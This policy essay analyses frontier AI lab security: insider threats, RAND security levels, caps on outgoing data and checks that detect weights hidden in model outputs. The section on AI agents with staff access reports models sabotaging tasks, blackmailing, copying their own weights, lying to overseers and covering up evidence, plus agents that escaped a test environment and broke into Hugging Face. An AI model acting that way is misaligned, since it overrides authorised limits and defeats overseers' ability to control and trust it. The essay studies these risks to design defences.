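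From these results, UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when given access. The results don't measure the chance of breaking into OpenAI. The simulated networks have no defenders watching them, the models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path through. The attacker also starts with access to the network, which is often the hard part. The Decoder reports that UK AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

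Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's technology to attack real organisations, combining about twenty AI models that each had a different job. The tools and techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many approaches. Lohn thinks this is a problem for the usual practice of layering many imperfect defences, because an attacker that keeps probing can find the holes in each layer. Even so, in April 2026 he called the risk that AI would greatly increase China's capacity for intrusion "more hypothetical than realized".

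Defenders can use AI as well. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. Lohn notes that most major intrusions have exploited simple lapses, such as default passwords, which an AI system could help to find, but he thinks it is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Frontier companies are better placed than most defenders because they can use their own newest models months before a gang can download anything as good. AI could therefore make criminals more dangerous to hospitals and small firms while barely improving their chances against a well-run laboratory.

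If AI doubled the criminals' chance of success in the worked example from 5 to 10 percent, they would still pose only a fortieth of China's risk under the competition goal. But the hawk would buy a different programme next, because the cheaper one would then remove 2.1 points per $100 million, compared with 2.0 for the other. Under the safety goal, criminals would overtake the Chinese state as the worst attacker if their chance rose above about 13 percent, whereas the hawk would not rank them first even if they were certain to succeed.

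But AI would help China too, partly by letting its hackers go after more targets at once. If China's chance rose from 20 to 25 percent while the criminals' chance doubled, the hawk would again prefer the more expensive programme, by 2.5 points to 2.1. After allowing for the difference in price, an extra percentage point on China's chance counts twice as much for the hawk as one on the criminals', while for the safety advocate an extra point on the criminals' chance counts 15 times as much as one on China's. The two sides could therefore move towards opposite purchases in response to the same news about AI and hacking, even if they agreed on exactly how much AI had helped each attacker.

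## Who counts as an insider, and which controls does each side want?

The insider in the worked example wanted to publish the weights, while hawks are mostly thinking of insiders who work for the Chinese government. Employees can harm an AI company for several other reasons, and a control that stops one kind of insider may not stop another.

Official American definitions of insider risk cover harm done by accident as well as on purpose, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo about AI models inside government agencies. Someone who loses a laptop may therefore count, just as a spy would. For an AI company, six kinds of insider seem worth separating.

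| Insider | Why they act | What they would probably do | Who has more reason to worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit or coerced employee of a foreign state | Loyalty, money or threats against relatives | Copy weights or insights in secret | Hawks, if the state is China |
| Thief for profit | A new business or a better job | Take whatever a buyer or investor would value | Both |
| Leaker on principle | A belief that the public should have the model, or the truth about it | Publish weights or documents | Safety advocates, if it is the weights |
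| Careless employee | Haste, habit or ignorance | Expose a file or let a secret slip | Both |
| Executive who misuses control | Power or money | Use the model without safeguards, or train it to serve them | Safety advocates |
| AI agent with staff-like access | A goal its developer did not intend, or a mistake | Sabotage work, or copy data or itself | Safety advocates |

The last column is only a rough guide, since published weights would reach China too. A single person can also fit several rows. Linwei Ding, for instance, took Google's secrets for his own start-up, which was in China.

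Carelessness is probably the most common of the six, and it can be hard to recognise. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists some of the slips that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for their developers, warns its staff about. An employee might name a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. They might tell a friend that they don't have access to a certain model, which reveals something about the models they do have. Or they might bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work.

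### Five controls that both sides would buy

Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 technical staff can reach a company's weights and that eight of them would steal a model if they could.

The most direct control is to give fewer people access to the weights. If the company limited access to 30 of the 2,000, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the eight still had access would be about 11 percent. The real figure would be higher, since an intelligence service would try to get its recruit onto the short list, but the risk would still fall a lot. RAND's experts disagreed about cutting access this far, to roughly the low tens of people.

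The objectors have a point that a deep cut in access to the weights could slow work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit group that includes engineers from the frontier companies, lists four kinds of work that require direct access to the weights: training a model, running it, fine-tuning it, and studying its internal workings. Much of the fourth is safety research, so a deep cut could slow the people trying to make the model safe as well as those trying to keep it ahead of China's.

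A second control, the interface, removes part of this dispute by letting staff work with a model without being able to copy it. They send their jobs to a locked system that runs them beside the weights and returns only the results. Hundreds of researchers could then use the model, while only the few people who administer the system could take the file. The system can also limit how much data leaves it. At one gigabyte a day, two terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years to get out. So "the low tens" may be a realistic limit on how many people can copy the weights, even if it would be ruinous to let so few use them.

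The company can require two people to approve any dangerous action by an administrator, such as moving the weights to another server. If each employee has a 1 in 250 chance of being a thief, as in the example, the chance that two people chosen independently are both thieves is about 1 in 62,500. This protection depends on the second person checking the request. A colleague who approves 40 requests a day without reading them adds little security, and a thief would soon learn who that colleague is.

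Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past the first three controls, but most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose that in a year the company's software flags 90 percent of the thieves and 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag about seven thieves and 40 honest employees. The flags are still useful, because investigators can look closely at 47 people but not at 2,000. The company also needs a fair way to clear the honest employees, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

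An insider-threat programme combines these controls with checks throughout a person's employment, from the background check to the exit interview. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff. People in the lowest tier get basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. For those in the top tier, investigators interview the employee and their references, the company closely monitors their work on the most sensitive systems, and some restrictions continue after they leave. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and they may not work there alone. METR runs a gentler programme to address carelessness among staff. It rehearses awkward questions with new employees, logs slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets well.

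Both sides have good reason to want all five controls for weights, because an output limit works the same way whether the person copying the file works for Beijing or wants to post it online. The controls are much weaker for algorithmic insights, because hundreds of researchers need to know the methods they work with, and no interface can stop them from remembering those methods. This weakness matters more to hawks, who care almost as much about insights as about weights. It also helps explain why the argument over insiders so often becomes an argument about whom to hire.

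### AI agents with staff access

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a laboratory needs some of the access an engineer has. Pistillo and colleagues report that in research settings models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights and lied to the people overseeing them. They caution that a model that does these things in an adversarial test will not necessarily do them in real work. But Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and worked together to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were seeking information for a task, and OpenAI had not authorised the attack.

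Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders. They are right about the damage, but the comparison is less helpful for choosing controls. An agent has no debts, relatives or passport, so most ordinary vetting is useless. But a company can put an agent through thousands of trials before giving it a job and record everything it does afterwards, which no employee would accept. The memo's recommendations use this advantage. They call for agencies to test each model adversarially for its particular job, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model evaded both the testing and the monitoring. Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access. Most existing insider programmes cannot do any of this, because the official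 definitions of an insider usually refer to "a person".

The draft SL5 standard treats misaligned or hijacked models as "a distinct form of insider threat". Thiergart and colleagues think the defences against them overlap substantially with those against states, although this first version contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. A limit on outgoing data, for example, would slow down both a spy and a model that tried to copy itself. A hawk who paid for that limit because of China would also protect against escaped agents. Hawks have some reason to care about those agents anyway, since Chinese hackers might take control of one.

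The two-person rule works less well for AI agents. Two employees are reasonably independent, but two copies of one model share the same training and probably the same flaws. If one copy would approve a bad request, the other very likely would too, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that many copies can go wrong together. A company that lets agents check other agents should at least use a different model for the second check, and should keep a person in charge of anything that moves the weights. It also has to protect its records. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical, because agents had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

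### Should companies screen by nationality?

Mahmood makes the strongest case for suspicion of Chinese staff. About 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions took their first degrees in China, and he thinks the vast majority are probably Chinese nationals. He adds that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires these nationals to help state intelligence, and that Chinese spies also put immense pressure on those who do research abroad. He concludes that one untrustworthy researcher is enough to compromise a company's secrets.

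The 38 percent figure comes from a 2022 survey that covered research institutions as well as AI companies, so it does not measure how many people with access to a frontier model are Chinese nationals. Mahmood's best example is also weaker now, because a judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions four months after Mahmood described him as a case of Chinese operatives using an insider. His central claim is still plausible, because the Chinese government can threaten a researcher's parents much more easily if they live in China than if they live in the United States.

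Lohn, by contrast, recommends that the United States attract and keep foreign researchers through visa programmes, more places for foreign students, and a climate that makes them want to stay. China already tries to bring researchers home, using rewards such as the Thousand Talents Program and coercion through Operation Fox Hunt. Lohn says American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped China do this. If an American company pushes out a researcher, that person may join a Chinese company and take years of algorithmic insights with them.

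Mahmood and Lohn share the competition goal but disagree about whether Chinese researchers help America's lead more than they endanger it. Safety advocates have less at stake in this argument, because nationality is a very weak predictor of whether someone would publish a model on principle or leave a copy on an unprotected server.

Suppose that 400 of the invented company's 2,000 technical staff are Chinese nationals, and that four of its eight thieves are among them. A Chinese employee is then four times as likely as anyone else to be a thief, a much stronger link than anyone has demonstrated. If the company excluded all 400, it would lose 396 honest people and still have four thieves. If it instead let only 30 people, of any nationality, copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them was a thief would be about 11 percent, as before. Adding the nationality rule to that limit would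 lower the chance only to about 7 percent. Screening by nationality therefore adds little protection once few people can copy the weights.

The rule would make more difference to insights, because the company cannot restrict those to 30 people. But it would also do the most damage there, since the 396 honest employees are the people who develop the insights.

Nationality is an even weaker guide if the adversary can adapt. If American companies watched only their Chinese staff, Chinese intelligence would have reason to recruit employees of other nationalities. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, were both American citizens with access to highly classified information. Changing citizenship also doesn't remove the pressure that worries Mahmood, because a naturalised American may still have parents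 in China.

Companies could look for the pressure itself by asking everyone, in vetting interviews, about relatives whom a foreign government could reach, unexplained money and undeclared second jobs. Many people under pressure presumably don't want to spy, so they have a reason to ask for help. They are more likely to tell their employer about a threatening phone call if they expect protection than if they expect to lose their access. A company that treats all its Chinese staff as suspects may therefore hear about fewer approaches from Chinese intelligence.

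American employment law limits how far a private company can discriminate by national origin. Government involvement could change this. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five tiers as the strongest approximation of the government's clearance system that is feasible for a private company, and leave open whether any private vetting is good enough for SL5. If it isn't, companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers. American security clearances are generally available only to citizens, so a company that required them for its most sensitive work could exclude foreign researchers without having decided to screen by nationality.

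### Who checks the executives?

The controls described so far all assume that the company's leaders are honest. An executive may be able to change who has access, overrule the security team, or dismiss the person who raised an alarm. The chief executive of an AI company could therefore be much harder to stop than an engineer. Even an engineer can have too much control, as when Terry Childs, who had legitimate authority over San Francisco's fibre-optic network as its administrator, refused to let his employer back into parts of it.

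An executive might use the company's best model without its safeguards, or give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. Mahmood takes the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" from *AI Integrity*, a January 2026 report on backdoors by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Unlike a model with a simple backdoor, a model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger, and would look for ways to advance somebody's interests in whatever work it was doing. Mahmood fears that Chinese agents would plant such a loyalty, but an executive would be better placed to do it, because they could instruct the people who run the training, while a spy would have to slip altered data past them.

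Nobody knows how hard such loyalties would be to create, but simple backdoors give some reason for concern. Mahmood notes that they are nearly impossible to detect once a model has them, and that training meant to remove a backdoor has in some cases taught the model to hide it. If this also holds for secret loyalties, the company would be unwise to rely on inspecting the finished model and would need to control what goes into the training.

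It could apply the two-person rule there, but an executive can pressure two subordinates almost as easily as one. The approvers should therefore report to different people, and the records of who changed what should be outside the executives' control. People outside the company probably need to do some of the checking. Even the draft SL5 standard makes the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, responsible for accrediting its secure buildings. That makes sense against foreign spies, but less sense against an executive to whom the chief security officer reports.

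An American executive who secretly controlled the world's best model would leave the United States as far ahead of China as before. Someone with only the competition goal therefore has little direct reason to want these controls, while safety advocates should want them badly because they care about misuse by anybody. Hawks do have an indirect reason, because they want the armed forces to use American AI, and a general would not want a targeting system that was secretly loyal to its manufacturer, even an American one. Mahmood reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, has named insider threats and model poisoning at AI companies as obstacles to some deployments.

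### Monitoring and whistleblowing

Employees are often the first to know if an executive misuses a model or ignores a danger, so safety advocates need some insiders to talk. They want companies to catch anyone who would publish the weights without frightening anyone who would warn a regulator. Hawks also need some insiders to talk. Mahmood recommends that Congress protect employees who report security flaws, because confidentiality and severance agreements may be keeping policymakers from learning the extent of Chinese spying. He quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the senators who pressed AI companies about Chinese theft, in support of whistleblowers.

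OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

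AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported on 1 October that, in its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers published a letter a week later, and OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for raising them. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the full reply, in which OpenAI also says it generally keeps employment matters private.

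All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning visible. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he first removed company secrets from the proposal.

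According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing the secret to The Information, which Greenblatt denies. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's email, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem. She also said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, though using it was not the only reason for the firings.

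The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it cannot publish without revealing the secret again. But the leak concerned the same subject the researchers had been warning about inside the company, so the timing fits their suspicions as well as OpenAI's. The disappearing messages are weak evidence too, because both a leaker and a careful employee worried about phone theft would use them. Korbak calls them basic good practice in Silicon Valley.

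People whose job is to work with outsiders will set off this kind of alarm more often than their colleagues, whatever the truth about these three. In the invented company, 40 honest employees come under suspicion each year, and a disproportionate number of them might be safety researchers. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the three researchers' warning that dismissals like theirs are "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This would be a harm under the safety goal even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

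Hawks can't ignore this downside either. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner himself was one of two researchers OpenAI fired in 2024 for "allegedly leaking information".

Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect honest employees and make real violations easier to prove. It would also help if staff could reach a regulator or a board committee through a channel that the security team could not monitor. Almost no warning requires an employee to hand over the weights, so a company can be very strict about weights without stopping staff from raising concerns. Being strict about architecture is harder, because an employee who believes that a new design will make models impossible to monitor can't explain this without describing the design. The design may also be very valuable to a competitor.

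### Outside evaluators as new insiders

The same difficulty affects the outsiders the companies have invited in. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators a place inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

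Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval before publishing.

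Adding six people hardly matters in a company of thousands, but it would enlarge a group of 30 by a fifth. The greater risk is that one organisation learns about the weaknesses of several companies. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. They then spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood, and they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A spy who obtained METR's notes might save months of work on each company.

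METR is much smaller than the companies it evaluates, and attackers have targeted it. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, someone systematically probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

METR's precautions are much like those the AI companies need for their own staff. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know what it is. METR also limits which devices can log in and which programs they can run. These measures would probably stop careless leaks and many criminals, but they are unlikely to stop a determined state.

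Even so, evaluators probably reduce the overall risk from insiders. They find gaps in the monitoring before a thief does, and they are among the few people on site whom an executive cannot fire. But they are not fully independent, because the companies choose them, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a problem.

The ban on sharing architecture details is harder to assess. Anthropic told its staff not to share them with METR because of a high risk of leaks, and a hawk would surely approve, since a good design could save a Chinese laboratory a lot of computing power. But an evaluator who cannot see the architecture may be unable to tell whether the next model's reasoning will still be visible. A company could let two or three evaluators study the design in a locked room and publish only a yes or no answer to that question. They would then be insiders too, and would need the same vetting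 as the engineers who built the model.

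## What does defence against top-tier state operations require, and whom else does it stop?

RAND counts eight routes to the weights that only states can use, and vetting and locked rooms don't block them. Many of the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 respond to these kinds of attacks. A state can train an agent and have them apply for a job, so SL4 requires vetting like that of Americans who handle nuclear weapons. A state can also pressure a company through its owners, so SL4 requires the company to vet its investors. It can pick up faint signals that leak from computers, so a company at SL4 keeps its servers away from windows and thin walls, and one at SL5 also adds noise and delays to its outside connections. It can send armed people, so SL5 requires armed guards.

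States also collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Updating software doesn't protect against these. RAND therefore assumes that some of a company's defences will fail against a state, and designs SL4 and SL5 so that others still protect the weights.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Separate protected servers with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot release the weights |
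| Outgoing data | A limit is one option for staff access (for example, under 1 percent of the weights' size a year) | A hardware limit on all connections together (for example, 5 percent a year) | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Suppliers | Reviewed, with security to match the company's own | Only approved programs, and hardware whose code has passed an audit | In-house, or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
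| Security team | Two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | Also a dedicated team that hunts for zero-days |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### From software to hardware

At SL4 the weights are inside a protected area, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, and may fill the USB ports with glue. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't meet these requirements.

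A company can encrypt stored weights, but its chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, which never releases the key and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code can output only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology was immature on AI chips and did not protect against tampering with the chip itself.

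SL4 also relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. A slow cable limits how much data can leave a server, because an attacker who takes over the server could switch off a software limit. Security logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them. Requests to the model pass through simple, single-purpose chips that cannot run an attacker's code.

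This only helps if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. SL4 therefore requires an audit of the code inside all hardware, and RAND named network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail an SL4 review too, because it depends on so many other programs. A company would have to do a great deal of work to secure it, or write its own.

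### Why eight layers?

RAND calls two layers of security independent if each would still protect the weights after the other had failed completely. If a state had a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer, it would get through two independent layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent of the time and eight about 0.4 percent of the time. If its chance against each layer were 80 percent, it would still get through all eight about 17 percent of the time.

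These figures are much too optimistic if the layers share a weakness. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting around all of them at once, for example through an administrator with access to everything, the overall risk stays above 10 percent however many layers the company adds. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers on the links between a company's sites, to avoid shared weaknesses there. But eight layers with no staff, suppliers or software in common would be very hard to build and even harder to verify.

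### How slowly must the data leave?

The effect of the cap on outgoing data is easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out would take 11.6 days at one megabyte a second, and 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes a second. A cap enforced in hardware would slow the copying even if nobody noticed the theft.

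The thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still perform decently with half a byte per parameter, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its full size.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Half a byte per parameter (500 gigabytes) | A tenth of the file (100 gigabytes) |
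|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year (RAND's 5 percent example for SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's limit for SL5) | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |

Rivals currently take about half a year to match a leading model, so a thief who needed three years to copy one would gain little. But at 10 kilobytes a second, a thief who needed only a tenth of the file could finish in under four months. The SL4 example easily passes this stricter test. The SL5 limit is oddly looser for a model of this size. However, several people would have to approve anything that left the isolated network, and the thief would have to use the entire allowance for two months.

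The cap also works only if dangerous models stay large. If a 10-gigabyte model became capable enough to worry about, an attacker could extract it in less than 12 days at 10 kilobytes a second.

### Why customers get in the way

A company that sells access to its model has to let a lot of data out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) states that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, whereas a cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows less than one gigabyte a day. If a token takes up about four bytes, that cap would allow 2,500 tokens a second, enough to serve 50 customers at a time at 50 tokens a second each.

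If the company raises the cap enough to serve everyone, a thief who controls the server can hide the weights in the model's answers. For instance, the thief might slightly change the wording of millions of replies, which would still look normal, and have an accomplice posing as a customer collect and decode them.

The November 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues proposes a way to detect this. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is, then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get almost the same answer. Under the proposal, the company would record every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server would rerun a random sample and flag answers containing tokens that the model would have been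 very unlikely to produce from the recorded prompt and seed.

Even without tampering, runs differ slightly because chips can round numbers differently depending on how many requests they are handling. A thief could hide data in these differences, but not much. A free choice among 100,000 possible tokens could carry about 17 bits of stolen data, while a choice between two equally plausible tokens carries only one, and most positions in an answer offer no choice. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

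Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent. They calculate that at that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through roughly a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That is a large improvement, and 200 days is about as long as rivals take to catch up anyway. But a thief who settled for half a byte per parameter might need only 100 days, and one who wanted only a tenth of the file might need 20. Unlike a fixed cap, the limit also rises with traffic, so a thief could take data ten times as fast from a company with ten times as many customers.

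It is also unclear how many false alarms the method would cause. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, while its introduction gives 0.01 percent. For every million honest items checked, the first rate allows up to 10,000 false alarms and the second implies 100.

The method assumes that the logs and the checking server are secure, that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and that the thief has no other way to get data out. A top-tier state operation would try to break all of these assumptions, so Rinberg and colleagues present their work mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, and as a basis for SL5.

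### A standard for models that nobody outside can use

The draft SL5 standard avoids the conflict by not serving customers from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it for a company close to automating its own AI research, when they expect a model's work inside the company to be worth more than what customers would pay to use the model. They plan for RAND's OC5 attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

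The company would work with these models on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware would cap how much data can leave each enclave, though the draft doesn't yet set the cap. To stay under it, the company could remove a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out of the enclave. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and anything too large for the cap would travel between facilities on encrypted disks.

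The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets. They would have radio shielding, soundproof walls, pairs of interlocking doors and no wireless devices. They would have windows only where safety codes require them.

The draft standard aims to protect the company's methods and prevent tampering with its models, as well as to stop theft of the weights. The company would keep all outside data in a separate area until it had screened the data for hidden attacks, such as text meant to poison a model in training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so even a company that followed the standard could not be confident that its models were free of tampering.

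RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Since then the field has gained a detailed design, a target date and a partial answer to the problem of customers, but some necessary parts still don't exist. For example, confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relies on the computer's main processor for some of its protection, and chipmakers do not claim that it withstands physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features take years to design into chips, so a company that wants them by 2028 must already be talking to chipmakers.

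The six-month delay before SL5 takes effect may also be a problem, because a leading model stays ahead of its rivals for about that long. If a company waits until it has a model worth protecting, its defences might be ready only in time to protect the next model.

### Could the government build it faster?

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that companies won't build this level of security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, led by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security services.

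Much of it would give companies help they can't easily buy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does, which matters because some AI companies' codebases have up to billions of lines. The government would release some of its technology for making chips tamper-proof. Every three months the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and stolen employee credentials, to find weaknesses before a foreign state did.

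The largest item is a set of secure data centres. The government would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. If a developer discovered after training that its model was dangerous, these sites could also take it in urgently. Full-scale sites would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

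Much of the tens of billions spent to defend against an attacker with $1 billion would presumably buy chips and buildings that somebody would have bought anyway, so the security itself costs less than that figure suggests. Nevo also asks the government only to create the option of SL5, so companies would not have to slow down until there was a good reason to.

China hawks have little reason to object to government ownership, but some safety advocates might. RAND's levels assume a foreign attacker, and American officials would have a good deal of control over these sites, where the most powerful models run. Safety advocates who worry about misuse by anyone would want to know who could stop the government from misusing the models.

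### Whom do these defences stop?

Defences against top-tier states would also make the weights harder to steal for nearly every weaker attacker. The slow cable that limits how fast a Chinese intelligence officer could copy the weights would also limit a ransomware gang with a stolen password, an employee who wanted to publish the model, or an AI agent that tried to copy itself. Safety advocates would therefore gain a lot from an SL5 built because of China. But they would be much less likely to pay for it themselves if they feared only gangs and leakers, since SL5 includes protection against attacks that few gangs can carry out, such as reading a computer's radio emissions.

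Distillation campaigns would continue against any model the company still sold, and the check that Rinberg and colleagues propose would only confirm that the distillers were getting genuine answers. Moving a model to a network with no customers stops outsiders from distilling it, but the company loses all the revenue it would have earned from selling access.

SL5 for weights does even less to stop know-how from leaking. A one-page description of a new training method is about three kilobytes, so it takes about a third of a second to send at 10 kilobytes a second. An engineer could also remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on compartmentalisation, dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

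Their five levels of protection for insights get much more disruptive towards the top. The lowest two are mostly good current practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying data, an insider-threat programme and separation between parts of the company's network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier companies could start on it today. At the fourth and fifth, a company might have its researchers work in shielded compartments and restrict their travel and whom they talk to. Protecting an idea that hundreds of employees use changes more people's jobs than locking up a file does.

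Protecting methods as well as weights matters most to those whose main concern is competition with China. If a company secured its weights but not its methods, Chinese intelligence would probably target its researchers instead. China would learn more slowly than if it had stolen the weights, and would still need chips to use what it learned, but after a few years it might not be much worse off.

A state could also steal from a less secure company. Suppose the leading company reaches SL5 while a competitor whose model is two months behind stays at SL2. A state that steals the competitor's model is only two months further behind than if it had stolen the leader's. The value of SL5 at one company therefore depends on that company's lead, and several American companies are usually close together. Shared government sites could protect all of them at once, but would also give an attacker more to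 gain from a single break-in.

### Would it slow safety research?

SL4 and SL5 bring serious restrictions and risks as well as security spending. At SL4, the security team can veto products and changes to the office network. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair it, even if the whole system is down, and losing an encryption key makes the data permanently unrecoverable. Keeping each enclave in one facility may also prevent training a model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical disks, but they call this speculative.

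Safety advocates have a particular reason to worry, because strict security could slow research into models' internal workings. Researchers in this field usually change a few lines of code, see what happens and try again. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives full access to the weights, which breaks its rules even at SL3. The draft SL5 standard also bans interactive programming inside the enclaves. If a researcher makes 20 small changes a day, and each has to wait a day for testing and approval, a day's work could take nearly three weeks.

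The draft is more lenient towards developing the next model. It would let AI systems write and run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, using code that humans had not fully reviewed. The rules could therefore slow the people checking a model more than the people and machines developing its successor, which would be a serious flaw for anyone who wants security for safety reasons.

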